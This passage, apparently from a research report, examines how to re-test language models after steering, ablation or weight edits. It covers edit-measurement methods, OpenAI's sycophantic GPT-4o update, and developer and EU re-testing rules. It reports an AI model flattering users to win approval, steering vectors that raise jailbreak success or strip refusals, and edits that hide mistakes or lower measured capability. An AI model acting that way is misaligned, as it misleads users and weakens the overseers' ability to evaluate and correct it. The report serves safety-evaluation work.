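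A more careful measure is the norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. For a rank-one edit W + abᵀ, the norm is the length of a times the length of b. Two edits with the same a, one with b = (1, 0) and the other with b = (0, 1), therefore have the same norm, but on the input (3, 0) the first shifts the output by 3a and the second does nothing. The norm also doesn't depend on the direction of a, which could make the model refuse more requests or use more commas.

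Experiments agree with the algebra: neither Anand's random noise nor Ong and colleagues' random steering had much effect, despite their size.

Developers can still reasonably treat a very large norm as a reason to test more, although a small norm doesn't justify testing less. Ren and colleagues cite research that links large weight updates to worse general performance, and extremely large ones to model collapse. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) found that the norm of the edited weights grew roughly exponentially as MEMIT edits accumulated in Llama-3 and GPT-J. Larger weights led to larger updates, which increased the weights further, and the activations drifted away from those the later layers were trained on.

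### Similarity of directions

Another common check compares the steering vector with a direction the developer does not want to affect, such as the one for refusing requests. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

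The best evidence for this check comes from Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, then sent them harmful requests using a simple attack that dictates the start of the answer. In five of the models, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much it changed the attack's success rate. Vectors pointing away from refusal made the attack succeed more often. In the smallest model, similarity explained only 2% of the variation.

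But when Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average effect on attack success fell by only about 15% to 25% in the models above 3 billion parameters. The altered vectors would have passed the similarity check perfectly, yet they kept most of their effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may recreate the removed part.

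Ong and colleagues found no useful correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusals. The correlations in their three models were −0.09, −0.10 and −0.02, while a working check would need a clearly positive one. Both groups tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain why their results differ. They also built their vectors differently, and Li and colleagues counted successful attacks while Ong and colleagues scored caution on borderline requests. The check may work for one kind of safety test and fail for another, so it is a poor reason to skip either test.

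Cosine similarity also does not depend on steering strength. At a strength of α = 40, a unit vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to some direction still moves the model's state by 2 along that direction.

Similarity is a worse predictor of side effects in general. Across all pairs of behaviours, ordinary cosine similarity explained 6% of the variation in side effects on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B. The best variant Ong and colleagues tried explained up to 23%. It uses whitening, which first rescales the activations so that directions in which they naturally vary a lot don't dominate. Whitening helped on the Gemma models but not on Qwen, and a developer would have to measure the side effects to know which version to use.

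Refining a symmetric measure can't fully solve this problem, because the measure will still give the same prediction for both directions. One prediction must therefore be wrong whenever the two effects have opposite signs. This happens in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affects the other.

Asymmetry explains only part of the failure. A symmetric measure whose only errors came from opposite signs would get the direction wrong for just 9% to 13% of the effects in those pairs. Effect sizes also differ between the two directions. Based on Ong and colleagues' figures, even an ideal symmetric measure would leave 35% to 41% of the squared effects unexplained, some of which is measurement noise. Cosine similarity explains much less than that ideal measure would.

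### The average difference in output

A developer can also run both models on ordinary text and measure how far their predictions differ. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P ln(P/Q)

Here P is the baseline model's probability for each possible output, Q is the edited model's, and the sum runs over all outputs. Identical models score 0. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) uses KL divergence as a simple example of how to measure an edit's side effects, because it registers shifts in probability that leave the top answer unchanged. The usual locality score misses these shifts, but averaging KL divergence over many prompts introduces another problem.

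Suppose one in 100,000 prompts to the retailer's assistant is a request for another customer's order history. The baseline model refuses it 99% of the time, and the edited model 1%. On that prompt, D is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99), or about 4.5. If the edit changes nothing else, the average D over all prompts is about 0.000045.

Suppose a different edit leaves the privacy behaviour alone but makes the assistant open with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Certainly" 40% of the time, instead of half the time each. D is about 0.020 on every prompt, so its average is about 450 times as large as for the edit that gives away order histories. If a retailer accepted edits with an average below some cutoff, any cutoff that allowed this edit would also allow the dangerous one. At a million conversations a month, about ten customers would make the critical request, but a sample of 1,000 conversations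 would have a 99% chance of missing it, and the measured difference for the dangerous edit would then be zero.

Looking for the largest differences between two models doesn't necessarily help. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) searched for the points in a response where two models disagreed most, relative to how uncertain each was. The search found no more interesting differences than simpler methods did. The paper's examples are about formatting, such as whether a model marks a heading with hash signs or bold type.

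Exaggerating the difference is more promising. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, researchers took the scores that each model assigns to possible next tokens, known as logits, and pushed them further in the direction of the change:

amplified = after + α(after − before)

Researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. When they amplified the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' logits, the rate rose to 1 in 30. The method needs only those logits, so it should also work for steering, though the published cases all concern further training. Goodfire warns that the method finds rare behaviours but overstates how common they are.

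*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) tries to estimate how often rare failures occur. The method amplifies a failure until it is common, measures its rate, and extrapolates back to the original models. One test case is a fine-tuned model that occasionally writes an insecure comparison of two secret codes. With about 1,000 labelled answers, the method could estimate failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000, whereas counting failures directly can take hundreds of thousands of them. Of 41 estimates, 37 fell within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

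That accuracy is impressive for the compute it takes, but ALE could still miss an edit that doubles a failure rate. Someone also has to specify the failure in advance and supply the prompts on which it might occur. ALE can therefore estimate how often an assistant leaks an order history when asked in a particular way, but it can't identify which ways of asking to test.

### Forecasting from the unedited model

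Amplification needs a working copy of the edited model. Ong and colleagues also developed a method that needs only the baseline model and the proposed steering vector:

1. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each unsteered model. For each answer they recorded the activations at the layer where they would add the vector and at a layer four or five further on, and a judge model scored it on all 67 behaviours.
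2. For each behaviour they trained a probe, a vector r whose dot product with the later activations predicts the judge's score.
3. They fitted a matrix W, the propagation map, which predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
4. To forecast a side effect, they multiplied the steering vector by the map and took the dot product with the probe, (Wv)·r. A positive result means that steering should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative result that it should weaken it.

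For example, let the steering vector for brevity be v = (1, 0), and let the probe for telling customers what to do next be r = (0.2, 0.6). Compared directly, their dot product is 0.2, which suggests that steering towards brevity will produce more guidance. But if W has rows (0.8, 0.1) and (−0.5, 0.9), it maps v to (0.8, −0.5) at the later layer. The dot product with the probe is then 0.16 − 0.30 = −0.14, which predicts less guidance. The method can handle asymmetric effects because it represents the steered behaviour by a vector and the affected behaviour by a probe, so swapping the two behaviours gives a different calculation.

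The forecasts were tested on vectors whose side effects had not been used to build the method. For each model, the table covers the 37 to 46 behaviours that probes could reliably recognise. "Flagged" effects are those forecast to be largest.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with measured effects: cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Rank correlation: forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
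| Highest correlation that measurement noise allows | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Correct direction, top tenth flagged: cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Correct direction, top tenth flagged: forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Share of the largest effects caught by flagging a tenth | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| Share of the largest effects caught by flagging half | 62% | 69% | 65% |

The forecast got the direction right for 68% to 78% of flagged effects, against 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It also ranked side effects better than cosine similarity did, but its lead in predicting direction was small enough to be due to chance. It is also more practical because it can be used for more behaviours. It requires only a probe for the affected behaviour, while cosine similarity requires a working steering vector, which doesn't yet exist for some behaviours.

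The forecast is much worse at finding the largest effects. Of the five behaviours it ranked highest for each vector, only 25% to 34% were among the most affected. Ong and colleagues got 42% to 54% right by picking the behaviours that had moved most when they added other vectors. How far a behaviour moves depends more on that behaviour than on which vector the developer adds. A company that edits its model often should therefore keep its earlier test results, because they show which behaviours are easily disturbed.

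To use the forecast, a developer needs access to the model's activations, which a company that only rents a model through a provider usually lacks. The developer also needs a judge model it can trust. The forecast gives only a ranking with directions, so the retailer can't use it to find out whether refusals will fall by one percentage point or twenty. Ong and colleagues tested it only on steering that adds a vector. Ablation and many weight edits have no single v to put into the formula, because the shift they cause depends on the input.

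*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tried to predict the effects of steering with sparse autoencoder features from properties that can be measured without steering. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan recorded properties such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of its neighbours and how strongly it affects the next-token scores. A regression then used these properties to predict whether steering the feature would have a consistent effect across contexts and how much it would disturb other features.

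Consistency and disturbance were both partly predictable, but the most useful property for predicting them differed between models. When Duan used the predictions to choose unseen features, both measures improved only in GPT-2-small, a model from 2019. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features predicted to be clean caused about 26% less disturbance than those predicted to be messy, with no reliable gain in consistency. In Gemma-2-2B, the reduction in disturbance was about 4%. Such a screen could help a developer choose between two features that would both reduce flattery. However, it assesses disturbance inside the model rather than changes in the answers the retailer's customers see.

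### Comparing the two models

Once the edited model exists, a developer can search for differences between it and the baseline without first listing behaviours to check. Researchers call this model diffing. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares it to reviewing a software update, where a programmer reads only the 50 lines that changed out of a million.

One tool for this is a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns from both models' activations at once. Each feature gets a direction vector in each model, and it counts as exclusive to one model if its vector is long in that model and close to zero in the other. Anthropic used an improved version to compare open models from different companies. In all five attempts, it found a feature in Chinese models that controls pro-government answers, then confirmed the feature's role by turning it up and down. But one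 comparison can produce thousands of features, and only a few may matter. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied the method to frontier models.

Small edits are harder for these tools. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to find the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. Crosscoders can also report differences that don't exist. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains how the training penalty, which favours using few features, can shrink a direction to zero in the baseline model even though the baseline uses it. The crosscoder may also list a concept as new when the baseline model already represents it as a combination of other features. A reviewer who relied on the list could therefore investigate false differences and miss the real change.

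Other methods subtract one model's weights or activations from the other's. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method of each kind and notes that their published test scores can't be compared because researchers tested them on different tasks. *Diff Mining* (2026) identifies the tokens whose scores change most often and finds that, even on unrelated text, these tokens can reveal what fine-tuning taught a model.

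These methods mostly help an outsider work out what someone did to a model, but the retailer already knows that it subtracted a flattery vector. At the layer where it steers, the activations differ by αv on every input, which is a multiple of the vector it already has, and the stored weights don't differ. The retailer needs to know how the vector affects the later layers and how that changes the answers.

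Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* compares two models' answers directly. A language model acts as an investigator: it writes prompts, sends them to both models and tries to confirm any apparent difference. When the two models were identical, it seldom reported a difference. The team also tried it on a version of Gemma-2-9b that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. The investigator never found that assumption, but it did find that the trained model gave shorter answers, stopped formatting code properly, and no longer mentioned being an AI when users asked about safety-critical matters.

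Google DeepMind counts this as a failure to find the intended behaviour, but the result would be useful to someone checking for side effects, because those are unintended changes. Behaviours that appeared only under rare conditions were harder to find. In one experiment, a model switched to British spelling only when the prompt contained a spelling mistake, and none of the 50 starting prompts contained one. In the example the team published, the investigator missed both the trigger and the behaviour, and reported a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?"

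The retailer could use the forecast to decide which tests to run first, and an investigator of this kind to look for changes that its tests don't cover. Neither justifies dropping a test for a serious failure. If the retailer tested only the half of behaviours with the largest forecast side effects, it would miss about a third of the largest actual ones. On four core safety behaviours, Ong and colleagues' forecasts had a rank correlation with the measured effects of only 0.18 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 on Qwen2.5-7B. A low forecast for refusals is therefore a reason to test them later in the week, but not to leave them out.

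## What do AI developers re-test when they update a deployed model?

Companies that train language models also have to decide what to re-test after each update, though they have far more staff and computing power than the retailer. The updates they have described publicly mostly involve further training, so their practice applies to steering and ablation only by analogy.

### One name, several models

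OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to it within a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. ChatGPT's users saw the same name throughout, but each update involved new post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a text-continuing model into an assistant.

Developers who sell access to their models usually offer businesses more precise names. A dated snapshot, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, is one fixed version of a model. An alias, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, leads to whichever snapshot the developer currently recommends, which may change. If a retailer builds its assistant on an alias, its baseline model could change overnight. If it uses a snapshot, it can run its regression tests on the new version before switching.

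A snapshot date identifies only the model's weights. A developer who adds a steering vector in the serving software doesn't change the weights, and so might not change the date. The retailer should therefore give its own version number to each combination of snapshot, vector, strength and layer. Otherwise, two test reports could use the same model name for assistants that behave differently.

How much a developer publishes about an update depends largely on how important the developer thinks it is. OpenAI writes system cards for what it calls "big new launches", without defining "big". A smaller change may get an addendum, like the one OpenAI added to the GPT-5 system card in October 2025 after updating the model to respond better to people in distress. The addendum compares the new version with the August one on mental health and emotional reliance, which is a regression test in the sense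 used here. Other updates get a line in the release notes or nothing. OpenAI didn't announce one GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

### The update that made GPT-4o flattering

OpenAI rolled out that update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

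OpenAI made this update through training, not by steering the model or removing a feature from it. In post-training, the company first trains a model on examples of good answers, then has it write its own answers and scores them with several reward signals. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, as well as changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

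OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose a plain answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user feedback for the rest, the plain answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so the model can learn to flatter even if nobody deliberately rewards flattery.

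OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. The five matrices in Anand's MEMIT experiment followed the same pattern. A retailer that combines a flattery vector with a small adapter for shorter answers should test the two together, even if it has already approved each one.

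OpenAI put the combined model through several checks before launch:

| Check | What it covered | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model behaved well in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm caused by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no separate result |
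| A/B test | Feedback, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Those users seemed to like it |

None of the tests OpenAI required for launch tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it had not made their work part of the launch process. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to follow progress than to stop a release. It checked for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, only in models that might be at the frontier of capability.

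In the A/B test, OpenAI judged the new model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well on such a test, however large the sample. The retailer would have the opposite problem, because some customers enjoy compliments and may give lower ratings to an assistant that has stopped complimenting them. A fall in satisfaction scores after the edit could therefore mean either that the edit damaged something or that it reduced flattery as intended.

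The expert testers came closest to noticing the fault, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically, and some were more concerned with tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good metrics and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### Withdrawing the update

OpenAI monitored early usage for two days after releasing the GPT-4o update. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

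This sequence would also suit an internal edit. A retailer that steers its assistant from the serving software can undo the edit by setting the steering strength to zero, provided nothing else has changed since. If it edited the weights instead, it needs a saved copy of the old file. In both cases, the retailer should decide beforehand which observations would make it reverse the edit, because OpenAI's warning signs before the launch were easy to explain away.

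OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a rough measure or an expert's judgement. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

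OpenAI committed to explicitly approving the model's behaviour at each launch, which is much less than repeating every test. One of the lessons it drew was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but it promised in response to tell users about changes, not to revalidate the model after each one.

Repeating every existing test wouldn't have caught the model's flattery, because OpenAI had no launch test for it. A full revalidation might have caught it, since that includes asking whether the tests are still the right ones. By April 2025, people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier. A reviewer who asked how people's use of the model had changed could have seen why flattery had become more dangerous. This review isn't needed at every edit, but someone has to do it periodically, and there is a strong case for doing it sooner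 when an edit targets personality.

### Anthropic's numerical test of 2025

OpenAI's launch checks mostly cover ordinary quality and safety. Developers have separate policies for catastrophic risks, and these contain the most explicit rules about when to retest a model. Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is voluntary and has changed substantially since 2025.

Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect in May 2025 and used two stages. A preliminary assessment asked whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through comprehensive testing. The answer was yes if either of two conditions held:

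1. The model performed better on automated tests in risky subjects by an amount equivalent to at least four times the "effective compute". This measure converts an improvement in performance into the extra training computation that would have produced it.
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar time because it had no good way to measure the effect of these improvements.

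If neither condition held, "no further testing" was necessary under the policy, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment. The assessment had to identify plausible ways of causing a catastrophe, test the model for the skills they require, and forecast how much the model's results might improve with further work.

Each update was compared with the last comprehensively tested model, which guarded against splitting a large change into smaller ones, the practice that worried European bank supervisors. If Anthropic released three successive updates, each equivalent to a 1.6-fold increase in effective compute, none would reach the fourfold threshold alone. The combined increase would be 1.6³, or about 4.1 times, so the third update would require comprehensive testing.

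Anthropic lengthened the limit from three months to six in October 2024, after finding that the shorter interval made its teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late and that the delay improved the quality of the results. Its experience is evidence for the concern the EBA raised about banks, that a demanding schedule can leave people with too little time to test well.

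Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran comprehensive tests on models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. An edit that only makes a model refuse less should therefore leave those capability results valid. But it could invalidate the company's assessment of its safeguards, which for more dangerous models included attempts by skilled attackers to get past them. Anthropic planned to revisit its approval of those safeguards at least once a year.

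### The current version

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the numerical test. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version listed on the company's policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has publicly released as of a chosen date, no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Anthropic writes a system card for each new model, but a Risk Report describes the company's overall position, including its safeguards, and may analyse similar models together.

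Anthropic's policy requires a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". The second is when Anthropic determines that a model in use inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated AI research that significantly exceed those it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish an analysis.

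Anthropic judges a public release by its capability but an internal model by its risk, which an edit can increase without making the model any more capable. Suppose Anthropic steered a public model to be more agreeable and this also made it more willing to hide mistakes. The trigger for public releases wouldn't apply, because the model would be no better at anything. If Anthropic also used that version internally, the trigger for internal models might apply, but only if the additional risk were large.

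Otherwise the edit would not be covered until the next periodic report. That could take about seven months if Anthropic made the edit just after one report's coverage date, published that report 30 days later, and took the full six months to publish the next. The policy deals with catastrophic risks. Anthropic has other rules and tests for other problems, including faults that customers meet every day, for which seven months would be a long wait.

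The policy also commits Anthropic either to maintain its safeguards, including its work on alignment, as described in its Risk Reports, or to track and report noteworthy changes. An edit that weakened refusals could count as a change to a safeguard even if nobody considered the result a new model. But Anthropic would first have to know that refusals had weakened, and it would generally report the change in the next Risk Report.

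The reports may also rest on assumptions that an edit would undermine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases part of its case against severe hidden misalignment on the claim that the specific processes used to train the models were unlikely to have produced it. Because that claim covers only training, Anthropic would need a further argument if it later steered one of those models or altered its weights by hand.

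### Why capability triggers miss some edits

Developers have good reasons to use a model's capabilities to decide when to look for catastrophic risks. A model that lacks the skill to help someone make a biological weapon can't do so, whatever its disposition, and testers can usually measure a skill more reliably than a tendency. Limits on capability can therefore support a strong safety argument even when nobody fully understands how the model behaves.

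They offer much less reassurance about a model that already has dangerous skills. Preventing harm then depends on the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, along with filters and monitoring, and an internal edit can change that tendency without affecting any measure of skill. For example, Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector made a model answer many more harmful requests without teaching it anything new. A rule triggered only by a significant gain in capability would not have applied to that edit.

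Even the decision to analyze a model's tendencies can depend on whether its capabilities have increased. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for each future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Sabotage takes both skill and inclination, but an edit to Opus 4.5 that affected only its inclination would not have required a report under that promise.

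OpenAI's policy on severe risks also starts from capability. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, beginning with biological and chemical capabilities. It took effect ten days before the flattering GPT-4o update was fully released. A more flattering personality does not increase a model's knowledge of chemistry, and OpenAI later revised its ordinary launch process in response to the update.

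In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI's older framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new one applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, when the concern is that they might get around human oversight.

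Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the framework two weeks later, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level. Both the level and the response to it concern what Astra can do.

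In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. An edit that changed only the model's manner would probably meet neither condition.

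### METR's broader trigger

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written a template that developers can adapt for their own policies. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR says the template isn't necessarily its ideal policy.

Under the template, a developer fully assesses large-scale risks before releasing a model, and again whenever there is a material change in factors such as its capabilities, propensities, configuration or affordances. Affordances are the tools, access and other opportunities the model has for acting in the world. A steering vector seems to fit under "configuration" even if it has no side effects. But it would require a new assessment only if the change were material, and the template sets no threshold for that.

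A developer that makes such a change on purpose must finish the new assessment before releasing the modified version. This requirement is stricter than waiting for a periodic report, and it suits internal edits because steering and weight edits are always deliberate. The template lists changes to inference (the process of running a model) among those that can make an old assessment out of date. A developer following it could not reasonably argue that a steered model needs no attention because its weights are the same.

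Developers don't run a full assessment after every change. During development, they run lighter, possibly automated tests at chosen points. METR's examples include each doubling of effective compute, the end of each post-training phase, and just before a model gets new tools. Once a model is on the market, these lighter tests may reveal a change in its capabilities and lead to a full assessment. A company could add a lighter test after each internal edit without much trouble.

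The template also has a shorter procedure for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. The new model must meet three conditions for each risk:

1. It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. It scores no higher than the earlier model on light capability tests, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
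3. The developer knows of no other difference, including in propensity or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is greater.

The developer may then use lighter evaluations and less external testing for that risk. It must still record its reasons and watch for unexpected behaviour.

Most internal edits would easily pass the second condition, since few make a model more skilled. The third is harder to apply because it mentions propensity but doesn't specify a test, and it relies on the differences the developer knows of and the effects the developer could foresee. Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector would be a hard case, because a developer could honestly have failed to foresee its effect on safety. A company that adopts this procedure for internal edits should add a short set of propensity tests to the capability tests, so that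 the third condition depends on measurements as well as the developer's expectations.

METR's template is about very large-scale harm, which a less flattering shop assistant is unlikely to cause. The retailer could still use the template's structure, running a brief set of tests after every edit, including some for behaviours the edit wasn't meant to affect, and a fuller assessment if the results changed. Some of METR's record-keeping would also be easy to copy. The developer gives each updated report a version number and a dated list of changes, and can refer to earlier reports for the parts that haven't changed.

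### Steering in commercial products

Few cases of steering in a commercial model seem to be publicly documented. In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought the bridge into almost any conversation. The demonstration lasted about a day and wasn't meant for work. Anthropic's system cards also describe suppressing features, but only as part of testing.

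The closest thing to a lasting commercial use of steering is Anthropic's abandoned plan to make Claude Fable 5 less helpful with some frontier AI development, though it might have used another method. The plan shows that a leading developer considered steering practical enough for a product, but not how well it would have worked.

Other developers may steer their models without announcing it. OpenAI didn't announce its April 2025 update, and outsiders would struggle to detect a constant steering vector folded into a model's biases, because the result looks like any other set of weights. The lack of published cases is weak evidence about how common the practice is. But it leaves a retailer with few examples to follow, because the detailed accounts of what a large developer re-tested, and what it missed, come from training updates.

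A rule that requires re-testing only when a model becomes more capable would also have missed the edit planned for Claude Fable 5, which was meant to make the model perform worse. Outside testers who measured the edited model's skill at AI research through the public service might have underestimated what the underlying model could do. METR anticipates this problem in its template, under which developers tell evaluators whether any training or modification has silently reduced, or could be expected to reduce, the capabilities being measured, and give them access to versions with the fewest safeguards.

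## What do laws and official codes treat as a new or changed model?

METR based its template mainly on a European code of practice, which describes how the largest developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and contains two sets of rules that could matter to someone who edits a model. One covers AI systems according to how risky their use is, and the other covers general-purpose AI models, including large language models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lawmakers amended the Act this year and it will take full effect in 2028. The rules and guidance covered here weren't written with steering or ablation in mind, so applying them to internal edits requires interpretation.

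### The same model for life

The company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledges that providers compress, merge and retrain models in ways that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, leaves it the same model. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) interprets this to mean that a provider's later development never creates a new model. If Mistral steered one of its own models or ablated a feature, the edited model would therefore still be the same model under the Commission's guidelines.

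That doesn't excuse Mistral from testing it. The provider must keep the model's technical documentation up to date throughout its life. If the model is among the most powerful, the provider must also assess its risks continuously, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. These duties apply whether or not an edited model counts as new.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these rules and bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to follow them.

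### When someone else edits the model

A retailer that steers an open model is an outside modifier, not the original provider. The Commission considers an outside modifier to be the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most capable models. The Commission's indicative test for a significant change is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original's training compute uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

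Internal edits use far less compute than this threshold. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 7.2 × 10²³, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. To build a flattery vector, the retailer might run the model on 200 answers of 500 tokens each. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this would use about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, 150 million times fewer than the threshold. Even training a small adapter on 10 million tokens would use at most about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, 500,000 times fewer than the threshold.

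The Commission plausibly expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly, but a modification below it may do so too. Glass and colleagues removed most refusals of harmful requests with a weight edit that takes almost no compute. Doing the same to a very powerful model could well change its systemic risk. The Commission describes its threshold as only indicative and says that each case needs its own assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more categorical and presents the one-third figure as the specific condition under which modifiers become providers. Under the FAQ, a company that removed a model's refusals with such an edit would presumably not become a provider.

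The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and it may change its approach as the technology develops. For most models, a modifier who becomes a provider must document only the modification and the data used for it. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

It isn't always obvious who counts as the modifier of a model. If a retailer fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service, the developer keeps the weights, and the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. The same question would arise if a developer let customers choose steering strengths. If the developer counted as the modifier, every customer's setting would be part of the lifecycle of the developer's model, and the developer would have to assess it.

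### Light tests and full assessments in the EU Code

The most detailed European text on re-testing is a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the code, published on 10 July 2025, as an adequate way for providers to show compliance with the Act. The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Alibaba, which made many of the open models used in the steering experiments, are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

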